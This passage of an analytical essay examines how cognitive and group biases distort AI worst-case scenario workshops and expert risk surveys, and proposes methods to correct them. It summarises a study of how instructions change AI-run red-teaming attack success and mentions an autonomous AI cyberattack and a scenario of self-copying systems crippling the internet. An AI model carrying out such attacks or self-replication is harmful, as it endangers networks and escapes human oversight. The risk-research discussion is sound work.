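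Gigerenzer (1991) criticised the whole research programme on such biases, and argued that many of the errors disappear when people think about frequencies instead of the probability of a single event. The health survey gives his argument considerable support, but frequency questions don't always prevent the errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and asked others how many would have "n" as the sixth letter. Words ending in "ing" are easier to think of, so the median answers were 13.4 and 4.7, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" also has "n" as its sixth letter.

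Frequencies are also hard to use for the largest AI scenarios. An expert can imagine 100 banks or 100 power grids, but there is only one world in which AI might cause a global catastrophe. Asking the expert to imagine 100 copies of that world may improve the arithmetic, but it adds no information. It is also hard to say how often real experts make these errors, because Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce them and acknowledged that the error rates were not an unbiased estimate of how common they are.

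### One story and everything like it

A panel that has learned to distrust detailed stories can easily make the opposite mistake. When someone points out that the grid scenario has only a 17% chance, or that its third step is doubtful, the panel may stop worrying about blackouts altogether, even though a blackout with a different cause would do the city much the same harm.

Suppose there are four other routes to a long winter blackout. A foreign state attacks the grid, an AI system that controls the grid makes a mistake, a faulty software update spreads, or an employee sabotages the equipment. If each has a 10% chance and all five routes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is:

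1 − (0.83 × 0.9⁴) ≈ 45%

The original story is still improbable, but the chance of a blackout is close to even. If the panel showed that the story was impossible, that chance would fall only to 34%.

Tversky and Kahneman warned that people overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed when it needs several likely things to go right, and underestimate the chance of a failure that could come about in many unlikely ways. Scenario writing encourages both errors because a story follows one path. Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but warned that using them as the main way to estimate probabilities can be highly misleading.

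Critics of AI scenarios often attack a particular step, and a red or blue team may do the same. Such criticism is a good way to improve a scenario and a reason to lower the scenario's probability. It should change the probability of the outcome only as much as that route contributed to it. A score sheet could separate the two estimates, with one line for "this story, as written" and another for "this outcome, by any route". The second figure must be at least as high as the first.

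### Imagining an outcome

A scenario doesn't need much detail to affect people's judgement. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated his victory as more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did.

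In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major end-of-season game. But the two groups' predictions of the team's win-loss record didn't differ reliably, so imagining a general success doesn't necessarily change every related estimate.

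Carroll attributed the effect to *availability*, which means judging how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind. Some students also had to explain the result they had imagined, but this made no further difference.

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments of this kind and found the same general pattern, but explained it differently. Koehler proposed that people who imagine or explain an outcome temporarily assume it is true and consider how well the evidence fits. Some of the resulting confidence remains after they drop the assumption. On this account, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true can raise their confidence in it.

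Workshops set many tasks like this. The delegates in London had to assume that each crime succeeded, and the researchers in Clarke's survey had to assume an existential catastrophe. Both instructions suit their purpose, but an organiser who then asks how likely the event is may get a higher estimate than if they had asked this first. Asking at the end of a long panel discussion, like those in Arizona, would probably raise the estimate even more.

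Publicity can extend the effect beyond the workshop. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (*Facts vs. Fears*, 1980) pointed out that discussing an unlikely hazard may make it seem riskier, regardless of the evidence. Their example was research that combined DNA from different organisms. Leading scientists drew attention to a remote chance that newly created organisms would escape, and soon regretted doing so. Speculation grew, the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

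Availability also affects which scenarios people submit. Slovic and his colleagues describe studies in which students and members of a civic organisation estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, which killed about 15 times as many, and that murder killed about as many as strokes, which killed 11 times as many. Their estimates closely followed how often two newspapers reported each kind of death. That doesn't prove the newspapers caused the errors, because editors may also print what readers already worry about. Still, participants who write down the first AI disasters they think of will probably submit many dramatic attacks and relatively few slow failures that harm one person at a time.

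The simplest precaution against the effect of imagining a scenario is to collect probability estimates before and after the discussion. If the estimates rise, the organisers can ask what argument or fact changed people's minds. A good answer is something the participants learned, such as that the backup generators use the same software, rather than a feeling that the scenario is now more real.

Experts can also look for reasons why the scenario might not happen. Earlier experiments had shown that people were wrong about 20% of the time when they said they were certain of an answer. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people general questions with two possible answers, and found that they judged their own accuracy better if they wrote down a reason against the answer they had chosen. Writing a reason in favour didn't help, presumably because they already had one. An expert estimating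 the chance of an AI attack could write down the most likely way for it to fail before giving a number.

### Unpacking an event

People also judge an event more likely when someone lists the specific ways it could happen, which is called the *unpacking effect*. Comparisons of AI risks can therefore be skewed by how many parts someone chooses to divide each risk into.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description has some amount of *support*, written *s*, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is:

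P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Now suppose A can happen in two separate ways, A₁ and A₂. The theory's other main assumption is that naming them generally increases the support:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

The two sides are usually unequal because people don't automatically think of every way A could happen. A list reminds them of some they would have missed, and it can also make the ones they had already considered seem more important.

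Suppose an expert considers whether AI will contribute to a major blackout within five years. "It will" has a support of 1 and "it won't" has a support of 9, so the expert's probability is 1/10, or 10%. The organisers then divide "it will" into an attack by criminals, an attack by a foreign state and a mistake by the grid's software. If these have supports of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, their total support is 2, and the probability rises to 2/11, or 18%.

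The organisers could equally have unpacked the alternative by listing reasons why AI might not contribute to a blackout, such as operators detecting the attacks, criminals finding it easier to demand ransoms, or the backup equipment working. If this raises the support for "it won't" from 9 to 15, the probability falls to 1/16, or about 6%. The expert's answer differs by a factor of three between the two cases, even though the expert has learned nothing new about the grid in either.

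Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed the main predictions of support theory, including that people judge an event more likely when it is unpacked into specific cases and less likely when its alternative is unpacked. The effect was stronger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, which is another reason to ask how many of 100 banks or 100 grids would fail, where possible.

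The theory implies that if there are only two possibilities, a person's probabilities for them will add up to one. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below one, and proposed an extension of the theory to explain them. Experts may have little evidence on either side of a question about AI, so it would be unwise to rely on the simple version of the formula to correct their estimates.

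Unpacking a risk into specific cases affects whether workshops shortlist it and how they rank it. A study that listed five categories of accident and one of attack might leave its readers more worried about accidents than a study that did the reverse. Organisers can reduce the problem by describing all the risks in about the same detail, and by unpacking the ways a harm could fail to happen as well as the ways it could happen.

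### What is missing from the diagram

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied the effect of leaving branches out, using a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. Students estimated how many of every 100 failures had each cause. Some saw the full diagram, with six named causes and a category for "all other problems". Others saw only three of the named causes and the same final category. Slovic and his colleagues later published the average answers.

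| Cause | Full diagram (93 students) | Shortened diagram (29 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | Not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | Not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

With three causes missing, "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, the sum of the last four figures in the middle column, but it reached only 14%. The students mostly moved the missing share to the battery, the fuel system and the engine, simply because the diagram showed them. Another 26 students saw a diagram that left out the battery, the fuel system and the engine instead. They gave 22.7% to "all other problems" when the correct figure was 61.1%.

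The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Estimates from those who saw the full diagram implied that "all other problems" should get 44.1% on the shortened one, but the mechanics who saw the shortened diagram gave it 21.5%. They did somewhat better than the students, but their figure was still only about half the implied one, even though they dealt with the missing causes every week at work. Only 29 mechanics took part, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

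In a follow-up experiment, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought that cars failed to start less often overall, so leaving causes out had distorted both the shares and the total. In the original experiments, according to *Fault Trees*, adding detail within the branches made little difference, but splitting one branch into two made it seem more important, as support theory would later predict.

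In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible reasons why people neglect the missing branches. People may not think of causes they can't see. They may be unsure whether a cause belongs under "other" or under a named branch. Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important, which makes more sense for a car manufacturer's diagram than for a list of AI dangers.

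Given these results, experts will probably assign too little probability to Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other". Even the median of 20% for "any other scenario" in Clarke's survey could be too low, for the same reason that the 14% in the car study was too low.

Organisers can ask experts for their own list of causes before showing them the prepared one, so that the experts have something definite in mind when they reach "other". This is better than making the numbers add up to 100, which didn't prevent the problem among the students and mechanics. Organisers can also measure the neglect by repeating the car experiment with their own material, showing half the experts the full list of scenarios and the other half a shortened one. If the estimate for "other" is barely higher on the shortened list, they know not to rely on the estimate for "other" on the full list.

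### Do scenarios make experts overconfident?

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected political experts' forecasts for about two decades, tried to improve their judgement with scenario exercises. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking experts about the possible futures of Japan and of Canada, from which Quebec might have seceded. Only one outcome in each set could happen, so the probabilities should have added up to one. After the experts worked through scenarios leading to the various outcomes, their probabilities added up to more than one.

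The experts had found each story persuasive and raised its probability without lowering the others enough. The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and are wary of grand theories. They generally forecast better than the hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, but their willingness to consider every possibility made them easier to persuade.

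Other researchers have found that scenarios can make people less overconfident. Paul Schoemaker (1993) reported experiments in which people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with several scenarios. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek (1996) also found that differing scenarios led people to give wider ranges for their forecasts. They measured stated confidence separately, and it didn't change in the same way as the ranges.

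Wider ranges are usually better, because people tend to make them far too narrow. Slovic and his colleagues report that when people give a range they think has a 98% chance of containing the true value, the value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time, instead of 2%. Experts also make their ranges too narrow. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation gave way, and none of their ranges included the answer, though each should have had a 50% chance of doing so.

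The two sets of results can be reconciled. Suppose an expert gives a 90% chance that a country's government will survive the decade, 5% that a coup will remove it and 5% that the country will break up. After a scenario exercise, the expert's figures are 85%, 25% and 20%. These add up to 130%, which is the error Tetlock observed. But dividing each figure by 1.3 gives about 65%, 19% and 15%, so the expert has also become less sure that nothing will change, which is the effect Schoemaker considered useful.

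Lowering the estimate from 90% to 65% makes a good forecast worse if nine in ten such governments survive, but corrects an overconfident one if only six in ten do, even though the arithmetic is faulty. Imagining scenarios leads people to assign more probability to outcomes they had neglected, which helps only if they had assigned those outcomes too little.

The number and variety of scenarios people consider also matter. Carroll's students each imagined one result and came to expect it more. People who consider several conflicting futures have more reason to doubt each of them. Worst-case workshops use several scenarios, but all of them end badly. An expert who works through six AI disasters and then estimates the yearly damage from AI may well raise the top of the range and leave the bottom unchanged. To widen the range in both directions, organisers would have to include scenarios in which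 the technology underperforms or the precautions work.

None of these experiments was about AI, but organisers could repeat the Istanbul test on an AI panel with little effort. Half the experts would estimate the chance of a two-week blackout within five years, and the other half the chance of an AI-assisted attack that causes one in the same period. If the second group's average was higher, the organisers could show each group the other's question and ask for a new estimate. Experts who then raised their estimate for the blackout would be admitting that they had overlooked the attack, while those who lowered their estimate for the attack would be admitting that the story had made it seem too likely.

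## How the choice of people, questions and format shapes the list

The organisers' choices about whom to invite, which examples to hand out and how to word the questions can skew the list. Panel members don't control these choices, so the result can be biased even if every member reasons carefully and has learned to distrust vivid stories.

### The same people at two workshops

The Oxford workshop on malicious uses of AI ended four days before the Arizona workshop began. Brundage and colleagues list 36 participants at Oxford, and the Origins Project programme lists 29 panellists at Arizona. Five people, or 17% of the Arizona panellists, are on both lists: Dario Amodei, Shahar Avin, Miles Brundage, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Jaan Tallinn.

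They had more influence than that figure suggests. Brundage and Avin had chaired the Oxford workshop, Tallinn helped to organise the Arizona one, and Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh each contributed to three of the six Arizona topics. The Arizona organisers announced those topics at about the time the Oxford workshop ended, so ideas from either workshop could have influenced the other.

The two groups had also read some of the same work. The Arizona programme and the Oxford report both cite a 2016 demonstration of automated phishing on Twitter, a 2016 system for altering faces in video, and Paul Scharre's 2016 paper on the risks of autonomous weapons. It is therefore not surprising that both documents include forged media and automated phishing.

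A reader who sees the same danger on two lists may take the second as confirmation of the first. Suppose a workshop lists a serious danger 60% of the time and a trivial one 20% of the time. Appearing on one list triples the odds that a danger is serious, and appearing on two independent lists multiplies them by nine. If the second workshop simply copied the first, its agreement adds nothing, and the odds stay at three times their original value. If there is a 50% chance that it copied, the two lists together multiply the odds by only four:

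(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6²) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2²) = 0.48 / 0.12 = 4

Twenty-four of Arizona's 29 panellists were not at Oxford, and neither were the three main contributors to the war scenario, so the overlap doesn't make the Arizona list a copy. But the field is small, and the same people take part for years. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-authored the 2026 Delphi study, and many of its authors served on its panel.

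### Examples from earlier reports, news and fiction

One workshop can influence another even if they share no participants. The London organisers reviewed the Oxford report, among other works, when they collected examples for their crime workshop. That report had warned about voice cloning for impersonation, automated phishing and attacks that make driverless cars crash. The London delegates then put impersonation, driverless vehicles used as weapons and tailored phishing in their top group. They may have been right, but their ranking is weak evidence that the Oxford participants were right, because the two workshops were not independent.

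Other London examples came from fiction. "Market bombing" updated a plot from a Cold War story in which Russia suddenly sells a huge stock of dollars to cause a crash. The news also had an effect. Drones had disrupted Gatwick Airport two months before the workshop. During the workshop, a story broke that OpenAI was hesitating to release a program because it wrote fake text so well, which strengthened the case that criminals could easily produce fake news with AI. Two of the Oxford participants worked at OpenAI.

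The organisers acknowledged that current events had clearly shaped the discussions and the ranking, and that some concerns might prove transient or parochial. They didn't say which final entries the delegates had added.

Starting examples may also limit what people add. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining Effects of Examples in a Creative Generation Task*, asked students to invent toys and imaginary creatures. Students who first saw a few examples tended to reuse features from them, and telling them to make something as different as possible didn't reduce this. If the same happens with scenarios, delegates who have just heard about drones will suggest more scenarios involving flying machines.

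Organisers can show participants the right level of detail with an example from a different subject, such as bioengineering. They can also hold back their own list until participants have submitted theirs.

### Domain experts and trained forecasters

Organisers must also decide what kind of expert to invite. The best evidence that this matters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Those contests mostly used questions about politics and economics that the organisers could check within a year or two.

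The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. These were the median estimates for AI.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The roughly 3% chance of extinction that Saeri and colleagues cite from the tournament is therefore the AI experts' figure, and the superforecasters' was about an eighth of it. An organiser could change a panel's result considerably just by changing the mix of the two groups. If each member gave their group's median estimate, the average chance of a catastrophe by 2100 would be 9.5% for a panel of 15 AI experts and five superforecasters, but 4.6% for a panel of five AI experts and 15 superforecasters.

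Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams within their own group, and then joined mixed teams that exchanged written arguments. Good forecasts and good explanations earned rewards. Even so, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a smaller, more intensive project in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent about eight weeks reading, debating and looking for the source of their disagreement. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, leaving the two groups far apart.

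In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which compares the forecasts with the outcomes for questions whose answers had become known. Over all these questions, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts. Both groups had expected much slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened by mid-2025.

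| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

This is a reason to hesitate before dismissing the AI experts as alarmists. But predicting how quickly test scores will rise is different from predicting whether AI will kill 800 million people. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the long-term risks, so organisers can't use that accuracy to decide whose long-term estimates to trust.

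Self-selection probably affects each group's answers. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying the danger. About 42% of the tournament's experts, but only 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat. Superforecasters earned their title on questions where "not much will change" is often a good answer.

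Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because they thought generalists lacked the knowledge to tell 24 kinds of AI risk apart. They acknowledge that specialists may be less well calibrated and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. They invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other panellists nominated themselves on a public form or came through professional networks. Of the 227 panellists who stated their type of employer, only nine worked at a leading AI company and 12 in government. Of the 211 who gave their region, five came from Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean.

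Letting panellists rate only the risks they knew about may also have raised the estimates, since people often specialise in what worries them. The researchers mention this possibility too.

### How the instructions frame the findings

The same people can produce different results when the request changes. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested this on technical red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system produce harmful output. They reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied along 13 dimensions. Some gave testers little more than the goal of making the AI behave badly, while others named one area of risk and divided it into subcategories.

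The researchers then ran a simulation in which AI systems played the testers. They started with five sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set for every combination of three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) and three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. For physical harm, the broad version referred only to "physical harm", the middle version specified loss of life, and the narrow version specified one way of killing people.

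An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks for each set and tried them on five AI models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results. Another AI system judged whether each attack had worked. The attacker and its method stayed the same throughout.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Risk described broadly / at a middle level / narrowly | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
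| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The effect of level of detail varied by type of harm, which the averages don't show. Narrower instructions reduced success for physical harm and for harm to autonomy. For psychological harm, the middle level did worst and the narrow level did best, at 22.7%. Organisers therefore can't assume that either specific or broad questions always work better.

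The kind of harm named in the instructions affected an attack's odds of success nearly as much as the AI model under attack. In the researchers' statistical analysis, a typical change of model shifted those odds by a factor of about 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm shifted them by about 1.24. The main patterns held when a more advanced commercial model carried out the attacks. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise can't show the absence of harms it never asked about, and that a success rate means little unless readers know the instructions.

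The results for examples and definitions are less certain than those for the kind of harm and the level of detail. The researchers compared original instructions that happened to include examples with others that didn't, rather than adding or removing examples. With only five originals, some other difference between the texts could explain the gap in results. The results for length have largely the same weakness.

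The study involved no human testers, and a workshop has a different aim. A tester can get a high success rate by finding one trick that works and repeating it 100 times, but a workshop participant who submits 100 versions of one scenario has contributed only one. Examples may have helped the AI attackers by giving them something to imitate, but workshop organisers want to avoid imitation. Organisers therefore can't use the exact percentages to decide how to write a call for scenarios.

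The conclusion about coverage generalises much better, because it hardly depends on who reads the instructions. The Oxford organisers asked about people who misuse AI, so the absence of runaway task schedulers from their report is no evidence that schedulers are safe. The wording of Arizona's call for scenarios isn't public, which makes its list harder to interpret. To find out how much the wording matters, an organiser could send one version to a random half of the participants and another to the rest, then compare the entries.

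### Facts that only one person knows

Organisers often bring different specialists together so that each can contribute knowledge the others lack. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, showed that this can fail badly. They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. The full evidence favoured one candidate, and 83% of the groups chose that candidate when every member had read all of it.

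In other groups, the researchers divided the evidence among the four members. Together they still had everything they needed, but each had seen only a few of the best candidate's good points, so the candidate looked mediocre to each of them. Only 18% of these groups made the right choice. They mostly talked about what they all knew already instead of pooling the rest.

Arithmetic explains part of the problem. If *n* members know a fact and each has a probability *p* of mentioning it, the chance that the group hears it is:

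P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 30%, the group has a 30% chance of hearing a fact that one member knows, a 76% chance if four know it and a 97% chance if ten do. Facts that several people know also get more support once somebody mentions them, because others can confirm them.

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of this kind, covering 3,189 groups. Groups whose members each had only part of the evidence were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full evidence.

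Researchers designed these tasks so that the shared facts pointed to the wrong answer, which would happen only by accident in a real workshop. Listing scenarios is also less vulnerable to this problem than choosing a candidate, because a scenario can go on the list even if only one person thought of it. The danger is greater when a panel discusses which scenarios to keep. If the staff planning the school trip spent the meeting on the tide, which everyone had noticed, the nurse's warning about nuts might never come up. Real workshops are also short of time. At the Arizona workshop, 45 minutes of open discussion left about a minute and a half for each of the 29 panellists.

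### Groups that become more extreme

People who lean the same way before a discussion usually lean further that way afterwards, which psychologists call *group polarisation*. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied this with more than 3,000 people on over 500 mock juries. Jurors privately rated how severely a company deserved punishment, then discussed the case. The jury's rating was usually higher than the individual ratings if those were high, and lower if they were low.

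When the juries set damages in dollars, the amount was systematically higher than the median juror's figure before the discussion. In 27% of the juries, it was at least as high as the highest figure any member had started with. For example, if five jurors in such a jury began at $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $5 million and $10 million, they would award at least $10 million, although their median was $3 million. The researchers suggested that it is easier to argue for a larger award than for a smaller one.

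A worst-case workshop probably has the same imbalance. In a blackout scenario, for example, someone can always add another city, but anyone who replies that the blackout would probably last an afternoon may seem complacent or off topic. The experts also share a leaning, since people who think AI is harmless rarely attend workshops on its worst outcomes. A blue team does little to correct this, because its job is to reduce the danger rather than to question it.

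The Persuasion Tournament suggests that a mixed panel avoids the bias of inviting only one side, although its members may not agree on anything. For a workshop that wants to report the range of informed opinion, a disagreement between 0.38% and 3% is better than a consensus among people who already shared a view.

### Eighth for concern, twentieth for severity

The 2026 Delphi study ranks the same risks in two ways, and the rankings differ sharply on overreliance and unsafe use. This category covers people who trust AI too much, depend on it emotionally or use it where it isn't safe, such as in a medical emergency. It came eighth when panellists chose the three risks that most concerned them, but 20th for severity.

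The two results came from different groups. All the experts could choose any of the 24 risks as a top concern, but only those who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity. For overreliance, that was 111 of the 272 experts (41%). Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have found risks outside their own fields especially salient. For example, a cybersecurity specialist who has watched a teenager confide in a chatbot may worry about overreliance without knowing the research on it. Anyone could test this by using the study's public data to compare how often the 111 and the other 161 chose overreliance as a top concern.

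The researchers' other explanation is that people may care about things the severity scale didn't fully capture. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, damage to infrastructure and violations of privacy, but it had no category for loneliness, emotional dependence or weakened friendships, which are central to the study's definition of overreliance. An expert who was very worried about these harms would have had nowhere on the scale to record that.

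The questions also measured different things. The severity score measured how bad the harm would be on average. The other question was which risks people were "most concerned" about causing harm in the next five years, so they could reasonably be more concerned about a moderate harm that was almost certain than a severe one that was unlikely.

Neither ranking shows strong agreement. Only 26.8% of the experts put the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, in their top three. That is about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random.

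A government would put overreliance near the bottom of its list if it used only the severity ranking, but in the top third if it used only the concerns. Publishing both at least shows officials that they have a choice to make.

### Do worst cases distract from present harms?

Some critics object to the whole focus on worst-case scenarios. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued in a published reply that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored the harm that companies were already doing with AI, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power. On this view, imagined catastrophes take up limited time that experts and journalists could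 spend on people who have just lost a job or a benefit because of a faulty algorithm.

The format of worst-case exercises gives the critics some support. Setting a minimum level of harm excludes injuries that happen to one person at a time, even when many people suffer them. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture a catastrophe from a security threat than from a gradual social change, which could lead them to rank gradual changes lower.

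It is less clear that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about AI as a threat to humanity's survival became more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern.

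That is good evidence about the public, but it doesn't show what happens to research grants or officials' working hours, which really are limited. People also disagree about which subject is neglected. Brundage and colleagues justified their report partly by saying researchers had paid more attention to unintentional harms, such as biased algorithms, than to deliberate attacks.

The same measures often address both present harms and worst cases. A bank that rings customers back to defeat cloned voices protects them from today's fraud and from a larger attack in future. Where the remedies differ, the critics' point is a strong reason not to treat a worst-case list as a complete list of priorities. A ministry that allocates its AI budget from such a list will underfund common, moderate harms, because the workshop organisers excluded them at the start.

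### Separate panels

Organisers can correct for a narrow invitation list by running two panels with no members in common, giving them different starting material and keeping them apart until both have finished. Agreement between the panels is then some evidence that the results don't depend on who was invited, while disagreement shows how much they do.

Two separate lists also allow a rough estimate of what both panels missed. Biologists use this method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. If one panel lists *a* scenarios, the other lists *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is:

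N = ab / m

If the panels list 20 and 15 scenarios, with six in common, the estimated total is 50. The panels have found 29 of these, so about 21 are missing. If shared members and reading raise the number in common to 12, the estimated total falls to 25. The panels have found 23 of these, so only about two appear to be missing. An overlap like the one between Oxford and Arizona can therefore make the list look more complete than it is.

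Software engineers have tested capture-recapture with inspectors who search the same program for faults. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (2000), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, found that it tends to underestimate the number of faults. Inspectors all find the obvious faults, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance. Scenario panels' lists will probably overlap for the same reason, so organisers should treat the estimate as a minimum. Nobody seems to have tried the method on AI scenarios.

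### Anonymous first scores

Collecting private scores before anyone speaks gives the organisers a record of the original spread of opinion, which they can't recover once participants have influenced each other. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, each several times. Students who saw other people's answers gave more similar answers and became more confident, but the group didn't become more accurate.

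After collecting the scores, the organisers should probably have everyone share what they know before showing the results and inviting changes. In *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) found that people who learned the other group members' preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that came afterwards and made worse decisions.

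It also helps to tell the group who knows about what. Stewart and Stasser (1995) found that groups discussed more of the facts known to only one member when everyone knew which member was the expert on which candidate. A chair could say "Priya has run a call centre" and ask her what the others have missed. This reduces anonymity, so it suits the discussion better than the scoring.

### Publishing the rejected entries

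If organisers published every entry they received and gave a reason for each rejection, readers could see whether the rejected entries were strange, dull or critical of a sponsor. Nobody appears to have tested whether publishing this information improves a scenario list.

The closest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers could once choose which results to emphasise after seeing them. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large American trials of ways to prevent or treat heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome publicly in advance, only two of 25 did. Other things also changed, and choosing a scenario isn't the same as choosing a result, but the size of the drop suggests that unrecorded choices can matter a great deal.

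Some rejected entries might give criminals useful ideas. Brundage and colleagues discuss the same problem for AI research and point out that openness is a matter of degree, since researchers can describe a result without releasing everything needed to reproduce it. Workshop organisers could publish a one-line description of a dangerous entry and leave out the method. For example, the entry could read "An attack on hospital ventilation, rejected because two members thought it impossible". Readers would learn what the panel had considered without learning how to carry out the attack.

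## How early scenario lists compare with what happened

Anyone can compare a published list with later events. To do so fairly, they need to check whether each event occurred, whether it did so within the stated period and by the path in the scenario, and whether it did as much harm as the scenario described.

### Scoring one scenario

A short story in Brundage and colleagues' 2018 report on the Oxford workshop shows why all four tests matter. In the story, machine learning gets better at finding flaws in software, and organised crime groups in eastern Europe adopt the methods after a year or two. The criminals release a program that locks people's phones and laptops until they pay. It infects hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each.

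In a similar case, Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026). Kumari reports in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that the hackers' system could find and exploit software weaknesses without human help. Its operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

The story's event and path match what happened fairly well, but its date and scale don't. The report looked five years ahead, to early 2023, and Google published its finding in November 2026. The scale isn't close, since ten million ransoms alone would come to €3 billion. A supporter could call the story a success by citing the event and path, and a critic could call it a failure by citing the date and scale. Brundage and colleagues wrote that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts and that some might not be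 possible within five years, so it would be unfair to score the story as wrong, though it shouldn't be scored as right either.

Vague scenarios are easier to match because even a minor event can seem to confirm them. The Arizona entry on cybersecurity, for example, covers a wide range of outcomes. At the mild end, somebody builds software that can attack a network on its own. At the severe end, rival systems copy themselves across the world and cripple the internet until engineers build a secure replacement. A reader who scores only the mild end will find that the contributors were right.

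Hindsight also makes old lists look better. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overestimate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Workshop participants may misremember their warnings in the same way.

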